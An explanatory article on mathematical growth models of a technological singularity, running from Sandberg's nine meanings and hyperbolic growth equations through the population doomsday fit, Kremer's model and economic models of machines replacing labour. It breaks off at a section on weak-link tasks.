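# Growth models of the technological singularity and their implications for political governance

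## What a technological singularity is, and the growth curves behind the idea

A technological singularity is a supposed period of technological change so fast that existing human institutions and forecasts no longer work. In most accounts the main cause is artificial intelligence (AI), though some concern technology or the world economy as a whole. The idea matters for politics because government takes time. Legislatures debate, courts hear appeals, and voters wait years between elections. Economists, computer scientists and physicists have written equations for the kind of growth that might produce a singularity, and these equations differ widely despite the shared name.

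The term goes back to *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary in which Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not quote von Neumann directly, so the wording may be Ulam's own.

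Both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. A function's size goes to infinity at a pole, but near an essential singularity the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, however small the neighbourhood around the point. Read strictly, the phrase describes losing any ability to say what comes next, rather than a quantity climbing to infinity. It is unclear whether anyone meant it that strictly in conversation. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered the creation of superhuman intelligence essential to the idea.

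### Nine meanings of one word

In his 2010 survey *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that the word "singularity" had acquired "an unfortunately large number of meanings" and listed nine. *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the survey in 2013.

| | Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
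| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop (the phrase is the statistician I. J. Good's) |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Minds smarter than human ones come into existence |
| E | Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer allows any forecast of the future |
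| F | Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation |
| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability together, until a crisis |
| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain becomes infinite within a finite time |

Sandberg counts A, B, C and G as claims about growth, and H to some extent. Meaning I is also worded as a claim about growth, although he found few people, if any, who think it plausible. E is about prediction. F is about a change of social order, and G ends in one. D names an event but leaves its speed open. Suppose that human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Without any acceleration, the machines eventually pass through the narrow human range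 and exceed it. Observers who are poor at distinguishing levels of intelligence below their own would see little change for a long time and then a sudden jump. Sandberg calls this a linear takeover. A government could therefore face a singularity of type D or F without any unusual growth curve beforehand.

The nine meanings fall into three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Sandberg credits the grouping to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who contributed to the 1998 collection of *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about three "schools" for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Yudkowsky argued that the groups are compatible only in their mild forms. In its strong form, accelerating change means that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future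 inventions fairly precisely. Extending today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong prediction-horizon claim that nobody can forecast what such minds would do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim that progress would depart from the old trend as soon as faster minds took over the research.

Bostrom also doubted that the world after the singularity would be unpredictable. Calling it unpredictable is a much stronger claim than saying we don't know what it would be like, since it means that we cannot know. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to steer events beforehand, because no present action would have foreseeable effects. Bostrom argued that if several independent agents were still competing, we would be able to predict some of their behaviour by economic reasoning, and much of the rest from the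 values of whoever built the first superintelligence. Planning for government has to assume, as he did, that at least some of what follows the singularity can be predicted.

The singularities on this list can also differ in scope and speed. A singularity may be local, when one system or a small group pulls far ahead, or global, when the whole economy moves. It may also be fast or slow, and Sandberg considers timescales ranging from that of computer operations, through those of hardware development and human life, to that of history. A slow global singularity might look like the industrial revolution, while a fast local one would give a state almost no time to respond to a single new power.

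Recent public use of the term is still inconsistent. On 20 May 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk posted on 22 July that it had arrived, and on 25 July Sam Altman of OpenAI made a remark that ABC News reported under the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* compared the statements and found that they used the same vocabulary for different positions. Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, objected that none of the executives had defined the term. He tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control and a future nobody can foresee, and judged that none had been met. Bostrom allows that people might not notice the moment. In a comparison that appears in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*,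 he says it could be like falling into a black hole, where the traveller passes the point of no return and everything still seems the same.

### The basic growth equation

The growth meanings are the ones that mathematics can sharpen. Let A stand for whatever is growing: a stock of knowledge, a population, the capability of an AI system. Write dA/dt for the amount by which A rises per unit of time. A simple equation then covers a large family of curves:

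dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace of growth. The growth exponent p determines how strongly the current level of A affects further growth, so doubling A multiplies the speed of growth by 2^p. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) takes this equation, with r in place of p, as the standard starting point for models of AI that improves AI.

When p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant, which defines exponential growth. When p is below 1, the percentage rate falls as A grows. When p is above 1, the percentage rate rises as A grows, and the growth is called super-exponential. In this equation, super-exponential growth is always hyperbolic, meaning that the curve becomes infinite at a definite date, called a finite-time singularity.

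The solution shows where the date comes from. Divide both sides of the equation by A, and the percentage growth rate at any moment is kA^(p−1). Call its value at the start g, and the starting level A₀. Then for any p other than 1

A(t) = A₀ [1 − (p − 1)gt]^(−1/(p−1))

and for p = 1 the solution is the familiar A₀e^(gt). When p is above 1, the square bracket shrinks as time passes. It reaches zero after 1/((p − 1)g) years, and since A varies as a negative power of the bracket, A is infinite at that moment.

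Take g = 0.5 a year, a very fast start. The table gives the number of times over that A has grown.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

After one year, an observer with imperfect data could hardly tell the three curves apart. After three years, the last curve is far ahead, and it reaches infinity a year later. It can do this in a finite time because each doubling takes only about 71 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes about 14 months, the second 10 and the third 7, and the endless series of these intervals adds up to exactly four years.

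The date is sensitive to both p and the initial growth rate. With the same fast initial growth but p = 1.1, the singularity comes after 20 years. With p = 1.5 and an initial growth rate of 3 per cent, which is closer to an ordinary economy's, it comes after 67 years.

Two other curves belong beside these. The first is the logistic curve, which has a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

While A is small, the second term is negligible and growth is almost exactly exponential. As A approaches K, the second term cancels the first, and the curve flattens into an S. Sandberg gives reasons to expect a ceiling. Resources run out, and even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds. A ceiling on knowledge is harder to argue for, because knowledge needs few materials. But if the number of useful facts about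 nature is finite, each discovery makes the next one harder to find, and knowledge too levels off. Early on, a logistic curve is hard to tell from an exponential. With k = 0.5 and a ceiling a hundred times the starting level, A grows 4.3 times in three years, against 4.5 for the pure exponential, and the slowdown begins only after nine years.

The double exponential errs in the other direction. It comes from the equation dA/dt = kA log A, whose solution is A₀ raised to the power e^(kt), so the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Ord suggests that this rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because colleagues help one another a little. The percentage growth rate then climbs forever, yet A is finite on every date. To check whether a growth rule reaches infinity in finite time, Ord adds up the time that each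 small gain in A takes, all the way to infinity. The sum is infinite for kA log A, whereas for kA^1.5 it is finite, so A reaches infinity by a fixed date.

A double exponential never becomes infinite in finite time, but it can stay ahead of a hyperbolic curve for most of the time before that curve becomes infinite. If the double exponential starts at A = 2.72, where the logarithm is 1, with the same initial growth rate of 0.5, A grows about 33-fold in three years, twice as much as on the hyperbolic curve with p = 1.5. (The starting value matters because a logarithm depends on the units.) The hyperbolic curve overtakes it only about three months before becoming infinite. A government would have much the same trouble with either, so whether a growth curve has a mathematical singularity is a poor measure of political danger.

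### What an infinity in a model means

No population, economy or computer becomes infinite, and some economists have therefore rejected any equation in which one does. Sandberg discusses Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who in 2007 set two conditions for a plausible history of knowledge: it must not become infinite in finite time, and it must not have been zero at any finite date in the past. The first condition excludes every p above 1 and the second excludes every p below 1, which leaves only exact exponential growth. The table's slowest curve, with p = 0.5, fails the second condition because the formula puts A at zero four years before the start.

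Sandberg replies that a simple model should not be expected to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, and physicists still use them, treating the infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. An infinity in a growth model likewise suggests that some factor left out of the equation will take over before the predicted date, or that growth will enter a different regime. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an actual infinity. A hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of A. On the p = 1.5 curve, A has already grown a thousandfold with more than six weeks left before the singularity, so a model that was accurate until then would have described nearly everything of practical interest.

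Sometimes the infinity is only an artefact of measurement. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. If a machine's success rate on some task climbs to 100 per cent, the mean time between failures goes to infinity without anything impossible happening.

This defence removes a bad objection but provides no evidence. Sandberg judges a model's plausibility by how well it fits the past and present, where nothing is infinite, and he warns that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try fitting curves that have one. He values the models mainly because building one requires stating assumptions, and because changing an assumption shows how much the result depended on it. His most solid finding is that one such assumption, even slightly increasing returns, can produce radical growth in models of economies, information and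 cities. However, the models cover some meanings of "singularity" much better than others. In *Models of different categories of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2011) matched each model to the meanings it addresses, and nearly all of them addressed growth. In the earlier survey he had noted a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and few models of predictability.

### Human agency and political continuity

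Fast growth might put human agency at risk, meaning the ability of people, alone or through institutions, to choose among outcomes and have the choice take effect. Von Neumann's career gives an example. Ulam reports that von Neumann, as a young lecturer in Germany in the late 1920s, worked out that about three professorships would fall vacant within three years, for some forty candidates. He also expected political events to make intellectual work very difficult. He accepted a visiting post at Princeton in 1930 and a permanent one the year after. He was able to act on his choice because he could see roughly what was coming and had both somewhere to go and enough time to move.

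Political continuity is the survival of a political order through change by its own lawful procedures. Between 1832 and 1928, Britain extended the vote from a small minority of men to nearly all adults, and the sitting Parliament passed the law at each step. By contrast, the First World War broke up Austria-Hungary, where von Neumann was born, and Budapest, once the empire's second capital, became the capital of a small country. Either political continuity or agency can survive without the other. Von Neumann kept his agency after the state of his childhood had gone, and a parliament could in principle vote lawfully to hand over decisions that its citizens would never get back.

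To control growth itself, a government would have to change a term in the equation. The exponent p is mostly beyond its control, because p describes how a technology responds to its own progress and cannot be set by law. A legal cap on capability would act as a lower ceiling K if the state could measure A and enforce the limit. The term a government could most likely change is k, which in the simple equation includes money, equipment and staff, all of which states already tax, subsidise and license. Reducing k earlier delays the singularity longer. On the p = 1.5 curve, halving k at the start moves the singularity from year four to year eight, while halving it after three years moves it only to year five.

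## World population and output as one accelerating curve

The best-known search for a growth exponent above 1 in real data used world population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to 24 population estimates covering the time of Christ to 1958. The curve becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, but they began from a biological argument. In most species crowding slows growth, because individuals compete for food, and the logistic curve describes the result. Humans can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population may therefore cope better with nature, so that the percentage growth rate rises with the total. The three authors assumed that it rises as some power of the population and let the data determine the power. They arrived at

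N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the year. This is a solution of the basic growth equation with p almost exactly 2, so doubling the population quadruples the number of people added each year. Each doubling uses up about half the time left before the infinity. The typical error over the two millennia was about 7 per cent. Von Foerster and colleagues reckoned that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

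Von Foerster and his colleagues also gave the date a margin of five and a half years, so the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to an alumni association profile in UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020). For the start of 2026, the formula predicted a population of about 205 billion, while the actual population was a little over 8 billion. Li, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (October 2026) that the date was a month away and the population was still finite.

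The table shows where the two diverged. The actual figures up to 1990 are those the economist Michael Kremer used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The figure for 1999 comes from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), by the physicists Johansen and Sornette.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth to next row (% a year) | Formula growth to next row (% a year) |
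|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.52 | 2.43 | 1.82 | 1.38 |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.79 | 2.02 | 1.60 |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.28 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 3.97 | 1.81 | 2.38 |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 5.03 | 1.31 | 3.08 |
| 1999 | 6.00 | 6.64 | | |

The population growth rate broke from the formula around 1970, but the population itself stayed above the formula's prediction for another quarter of a century. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead of schedule in 1994. Checking the forecast against population size alone would therefore have seemed to confirm it long after the mechanism had failed.

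### More people, more ideas

Kremer derived the feedback between population and growth, which von Foerster's group had assumed, from two older ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that population grows until it reaches the number of people existing technology can feed. The second is that more people means more inventors. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population gets more ideas at the same cost for each.

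In Kremer's model, A is the level of technology and N is the population. Land is fixed, so output is AN^α, with α between 0 and 1, and output per person is AN^(α−1), which falls as more people share the same land. Population rises when output per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Kremer first assumes that population adjusts instantly, so output per person stays at subsistence and N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). The percentage growth rate of population is therefore 1/(1−α) times that of technology. If 1−α is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate of land's share of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

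Now add the inventors. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population, so technology grows at the percentage rate gN, where g is research productivity per person. Population then grows at the rate gN/(1−α), and multiplying by N gives the number of people added per year:

dN/dt = [g/(1−α)] N²

N appears twice because the number of children and the number of new ideas are both proportional to the number of people. This is hyperbolic growth with p = 2, the value that von Foerster's group had found by fitting population data. Growth is still hyperbolic under the weaker assumption that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, which lowers p only to about 1.67.

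Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between 1,000,000 BC and 1990, comparing the population at the start of each period with the growth rate that followed. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. The fitted line passed through zero, within its margin of error, as the theory requires, and population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth. Starting the sample in 200 BC hardly changed the slope, which would have been zero if technology had improved independently of population. With this slope and the population of 1960, the equation gives an infinite population in about 2023, close to the doomsday date.

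Kremer's second test used geography. Around 10,000 BC rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If people produce technology, the larger territories, which began with more people, should have progressed faster. By 1500 the Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026, while the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Estimates for Tasmania lie on both sides of Australia's, but the Tasmanians had simpler tools. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four regions still inhabited would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order of technology. But five places are a very small sample, and they also differed in crops, animals and climate. When Kremer fitted the model to the Old World, it predicted about a sixth of the density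 estimated for the Americas.

### Later models and later dates

The historian Andrey Korotayev dropped the assumption of instant adjustment. In the version that Sandberg gives, population follows a logistic curve whose ceiling rises with technology, while technology grows in proportion to both population and itself:

dN/dt = a(bA − N)N and dA/dt = cNA

Here a, b and c are constants, and bA is the number of people that technology can support. As long as N stays below bA, the two equations produce hyperbolic growth. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* also starts from von Foerster's formula, but makes the broader claim that "rigorous and sufficiently simple macrolaws" can describe social evolution.

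Johansen and Sornette calculated later dates. Their plain power law for population from year 0 to 1998 becomes infinite in about 2078, and its exponent corresponds to p of about 1.5. They did not trust dates from such fits, because curves with quite different dates fitted almost equally well. They therefore added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, a pattern they knew from the failure of materials under stress. This gave 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and world output. The oscillations make the curve more flexible, so it will always fit at least as well as the plain power law. Both dates were at least a quarter of a century later than the one the *Doomsday* paper had predicted four decades earlier.

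Both of these fits give a single best date, with an error margin added afterwards. David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built the uncertainty into the growth process. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) models gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, with random disturbances at every moment. These disturbances change the size of the economy and therefore its later growth, so the model produces a range of paths and a probability for each date. Starting from output in 2019, nearly all the paths explode, half of them by 2047. Roodman (2026), a later version of the paper, still gives 2047.

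Roodman also reports that most past observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model would have predicted. A well-calibrated model would put only a fifth of them there, so the record is smoother than the model's randomness implies, perhaps because the estimates for remote periods are smooth. He concedes that a model with several variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, his popular account, objects that the explosion follows directly from assuming that innovation grows with population, and that the stochastic calculus adds little.

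The objection is fair about infinite output, which Roodman does not believe in either. If the model includes natural resources that growth can use up, output stays finite and an explosion can turn into an implosion. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman takes the tendency to explode as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable.

### Hanson's three eras

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) modeled the same history as a series of three exponential growth modes, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry, which he fitted to about two million years of world output. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first mode, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. The growth rate hardly changes within a mode. Then new technology changes the structure of the economy, and growth becomes more than a hundred times as fast in less time than output took to double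 under the old mode. Sandberg notes that a hyperbola fitted the data worse.

The third figure, a doubling time of 6.3 years, implies growth of nearly 12 per cent a year, but world output now grows at about 3 per cent. In Hanson's fit, 6.3 years must therefore be the doubling time that the industrial economy is approaching, so the world economy would still be completing its most recent transition.

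The two readings describe the past in fairly similar ways but lead to different expectations. If growth is hyperbolic, it should speed up visibly for years before anything dramatic happens. On Hanson's reading, a long period of steady growth is normal and gives no warning of the next step. A new step as large as either of the earlier two would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days. Hanson suggested that it might come this century if each mode lasts for roughly the same number of doublings, though two earlier transitions are little evidence on which to base a date.

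### Weak early data

Both readings depend on guesses about the distant past. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main source gives a world population of 7 million, and another of his sources, Edward Deevey, gives 86.5 million. On Deevey's figures, growth between 4000 BC and the year 1 was about six times slower than in the four millennia before. Yet when Kremer ran his regression on Deevey's figures, he found practically the same slope, 0.52. The slope barely changes, despite the twelvefold difference in the estimates for 4000 BC, only because the last few centuries determine it.

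Kremer can reasonably reply that random errors in the counts would tend to hide his pattern, because an underestimate of the population at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. No one doubts that early growth was tiny. It averaged less than 0.001 per cent a year before farming, 0.037 per cent from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and 0.073 per cent from then until 1600. So growth did accelerate before the industrial revolution, but we cannot tell from three averages whether it followed a hyperbola or Hanson's steps.

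The figures for output are weaker still, and they depend partly on the figures for population. DeLong (1998) built his series of world output on Kremer's population estimates and, as Hanson explains, filled in income per person for the missing centuries from its relation to population growth between roughly 1850 and 1950. Hanson used this series, and so did Johansen and Sornette, so their finding that population and output point to the same date is much weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. The main alternative is Angus Maddison's series, but its estimates for the time before 1500 draw heavily on the same 1978 population atlas that Kremer used, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

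Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made the general case against the hyperbola in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the early data are too poor to establish a smooth acceleration, and that a jump in growth around the industrial revolution could also explain the record.

Kremer's own checks partly support the objection. He lengthened his sample one period at a time, counting every period equally. The link between population and growth held until the second century and then disappeared until 1000. It failed again during the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and after 1500 it held except from 1600 to 1650. If longer periods count for more, which Kremer considers correct, the link holds from 4000 BC onward. The case for hyperbolic growth before industrialization therefore depends partly on how one weights a few dozen rough estimates.

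### Falling birth rates

The demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones as countries grow richer, is stronger evidence against extending the curve. In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to respond to new technology, so incomes rise above subsistence as technology speeds up. Beyond a certain income, people have fewer children, and better technology no longer leads to faster population growth. If N then stays constant, the equation for technology, dA/dt = gNA, gives ordinary exponential growth, with p = 1.

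This fits the experience of the richest economies. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson dates the break there to about 1880. Output per person at the economic frontier has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. World population growth kept rising until about 1970 because most people lived in countries where birth rates fell later.

Defenders of the hyperbola have several replies. Francis Heylighen, as reported by Sandberg, suggests that parents with fewer children invest more in each, so technology need not slow down along with population. Sergei Kapitza kept the square law but added a limit on how fast humans can reproduce, which removes the infinity and puts the turning point of population growth at about 2000. Johansen and Sornette interpret the 1970 peak as the first stage of the transition they predict, since real systems round off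 before a mathematical singularity. That reply makes the theory harder to test, because acceleration and slowdown would then both count in its favour. Davidson's reply is more useful because it specifies a condition for renewed acceleration. In the old feedback loop, ideas raised output, output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. The loop could close again if AI systems took the place of the additional people. Until something closes it, the mechanism behind the predicted dates is missing, though growth could still speed up again for other reasons.

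### What a government could change

None of these equations includes a variable for government. Between 1600 and 1650, the Ming dynasty fell, China lost some 20 million people, and the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe. Kremer's table lists world population as 545 million in both years, with growth resuming afterward. In the model, the upheaval in China is a random disturbance around the trend. World growth can therefore keep accelerating over the centuries while individual states collapse, so a government cannot use the curve to estimate its own chances of survival.

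Johansen and Sornette expect a "change of regime" before growth reaches infinity, by which they mean a new pattern of growth, not a new form of government. Sandberg mentions Meyer and Vallée, who in 1975 expected hyperbolic growth in technology to end in either "soft regulation" or catastrophe. In Rein Taagepera's 1979 model, the outcome depends on which limit growth meets first. If resources run out first, population levels off and probably declines, whereas successful recycling lets hyperbolic growth continue for a while. Voluntary small families and mass famine would both end hyperbolic population growth, and von Foerster's formula does not distinguish between them.

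A government could act on two of the variables in these models, population and research productivity. Von Foerster's group proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold world population constant by matching births to deaths. In 1960 this meant roughly halving the birth rate, and the suggestions they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. In Kremer's model, subsidies for children might slow invention at first by lowering incomes but speed it up in the long run. He warned against reading his paper as a call for a larger population.

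Research productivity depends on institutions, but inventions cross borders. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented. A state that restrained its own inventors would therefore barely slow the growth of world population and output, and if it paid for more births, other countries would share the resulting ideas. Even a world government with full control of births would have to wait about twenty years before the number of adult inventors changed.

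## Economic models in which machines replace labour

Since the late nineteenth century, rising output in rich countries has gone into more machines rather than a larger population. Standard growth models describe an economy in which capital accumulates and labour does not, and they produce steady growth. The same models can behave very differently once machines do people's work.

### Why labour keeps growth steady

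The usual starting point is

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A the level of technology, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and L the number of workers. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about a third in rich economies. Each year people save a fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while some of the old capital wears out.

If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent, because each machine has fewer workers to run it. Wear and tear doubles, however, so at some point all saving goes to replacing worn-out capital, and accumulation alone can't raise output further. Lasting growth in output per worker has to come from technology. If technology improves at the rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1−α). With α at a third and g at 1.3 per cent, that is about 2 per cent a year, close to the growth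 rate of the richest economies since 1900.

If machines could do a larger share of the work, α would rise. At α = 0.9, the same progress in technology would give growth of 13 per cent a year. At α = 1, labour drops out of the equation and output is AK. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and the extra output pays for more machines.

Most models of this kind take the growth of technology as given, so they reproduce steady growth without explaining it. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson found that models built to explain steady growth usually need some parameter to have exactly the right value. If the value is slightly different, growth dies away or output tends to infinity. Davidson put a probability of about 75 per cent on the explanation that a growing number of researchers has offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, growth should slow this century as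 population growth slows. Past steady growth is therefore weaker evidence of future steady growth than it seems.

### Hanson's machine workers

Robin Hanson made an early attempt to work out the consequences in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998). He distinguished ordinary computers, which help workers, from machines intelligent enough to replace them. In his model, the intelligent machines are at first too expensive to build, and wages rise with output per head. As computer prices keep falling, machine workers eventually become a profitable investment, and investors can then add labour as fast as they can pay for it.

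Hanson's steady growth rate, slightly rearranged, is

(a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, h the growth of the human population and c the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure the importance of human labour, ordinary capital and computers. He set them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, with technology growing at 1 per cent a year, population at 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halving every two years, which makes c about 35 per cent. The formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent. When machines replace workers, labour's weight moves to computers, so α falls to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 per cent a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

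The jump occurs because the rapid fall in computer prices now applies to 27 per cent of the inputs instead of 2 per cent, and because investment can increase more of the inputs. Hanson regarded the result as conservative, since faster economic growth does not speed up technological improvement in this version. He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. Lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated without end instead of settling at a steady rate. Because such small changes alter the result so much, the model can show that an explosion is possible but not when it would happen.

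### Two kinds of explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) distinguishes two outcomes that writers on the singularity often confuse. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

If machines perform every task in producing goods, output is AK and, ignoring depreciation, grows at the rate g + sA. This rate keeps rising because A does, which makes this a Type I explosion. The explosion can still be slow. If technology improves by 2 per cent a year, sA takes 35 years to double.

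Automating research has a stronger effect. If machines do all of it, the equation for new ideas becomes

dA/dt = KA^θ

where θ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders further discovery. Ideas raise output, some of the output becomes capital, and the capital produces more ideas. Aghion and colleagues simplify by putting A in place of K, which turns this into the basic growth equation with p = 1 + θ. Any θ above zero leads to a Type II explosion. If discoveries get harder as knowledge grows, θ may be negative, and growth in this version slows down even with no humans in the laboratory.

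An explosion may not require machines to do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a condition for partial automation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can.) Let Φ be the automated share of the tasks in producing goods and Γ the automated share in research. Output becomes infinite in finite time if

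Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

This follows from a short calculation. When capital keeps pace with output, it grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−Φ)), so more automation in production means more capital for each improvement in technology. That capital enters the production of ideas with exponent Γ. This gives the basic growth equation with p = θ + Γ/(1−Φ), and for θ below 1, p exceeds 1 exactly when the condition holds. If automation has gone equally far in production and research, the explosion begins once the automated share of tasks passes one-half for θ = 0, two-thirds for θ = −1, and four-fifths for θ = −3. Enough automation can therefore cause an explosion even when ideas get much harder to find.

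Aghion and colleagues had already argued that partial automation could be enough. Charles Jones later noted that the last step of their published proof was wrong and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one. The condition depends on a strong assumption about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Korinek and Suh set the elasticity at one for this result. At that value, unlimited amounts of the automated tasks could raise output without limit even if everything else stayed fixed.

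### Four scenarios for automation

Korinek and Suh use a lower elasticity, 0.5, for most of their simulations. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to perform them, and they assume that the limit of what machines can do rises exponentially. The results depend on how many very demanding tasks human work contains.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output |
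| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In these runs, output grows by about 2 per cent a year under business as usual and by 18 per cent once machines can do everything. The higher figure follows from four assumed values. Capital yields 50 per cent a year. Subtracting 10 per cent for depreciation and 4 per cent for the rate at which people discount the future leaves 36 per cent, which is then divided by a preference parameter of 2. If capital yielded 40 per cent, growth would be 13 per cent. None of these rates reaches the 30 per cent that counts as explosive, because technology in these runs only takes over tasks.

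Scarce materials could stop even this growth. When Korinek and Suh give minerals or some other fixed input a 10 per cent weight in production, extra capital again adds less and less, and the economy eventually stagnates. They expect fixed inputs eventually to hold back automated research too, but they do not model the two effects together.

### Judgements about explosive growth

Trammell and Korinek find in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that, in standard models, AI can lower the growth rate, raise it permanently to a new level, or cause either type of explosion. Davidson concluded in 2021 that growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain", and he considered stagnation highly plausible too. His case for an explosion assumed that AI could replace people very effectively in both production and research.

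In the best long-range survey Davidson could find, economists forecast on average that world output per person would grow by 2.1 per cent a year up to 2100, and all of them thought it 90 per cent likely that the rate would stay below 5 per cent. The survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and included no questions about AI or explosive growth, so it is weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could replace labour.

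Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu came close to Davidson's view in a 2023 review of the arguments. They thought AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now if it replaced human labour across the board, but they did not think the evidence justified high confidence. They relied on three mechanisms: digital workers are an input that investment can multiply, their number could grow very fast, and rapid automation would add a large one-time gain.

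GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, links these mechanisms to spending on computing. Automation advances at a set pace in Korinek and Suh's simulations, regardless of investment, but in GATE it depends on investment in chips and better algorithms, which allow AI to take over more tasks. Part of the additional output then finances further investment. Fast changes in investment carry extra costs. Users can alter the assumptions, so the model produces many possible growth paths rather than a single forecast.

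Some AI developers already plan around such results. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite economic growth models as grounds for treating a runaway loop of automated research as plausible. They warn that such a loop would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react.

### When the slowest task governs output

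The main economic objection is that tasks often complement one another. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs surgeons, beds and nurses. Economists call such tasks weak links and model them with an elasticity of substitution below one.

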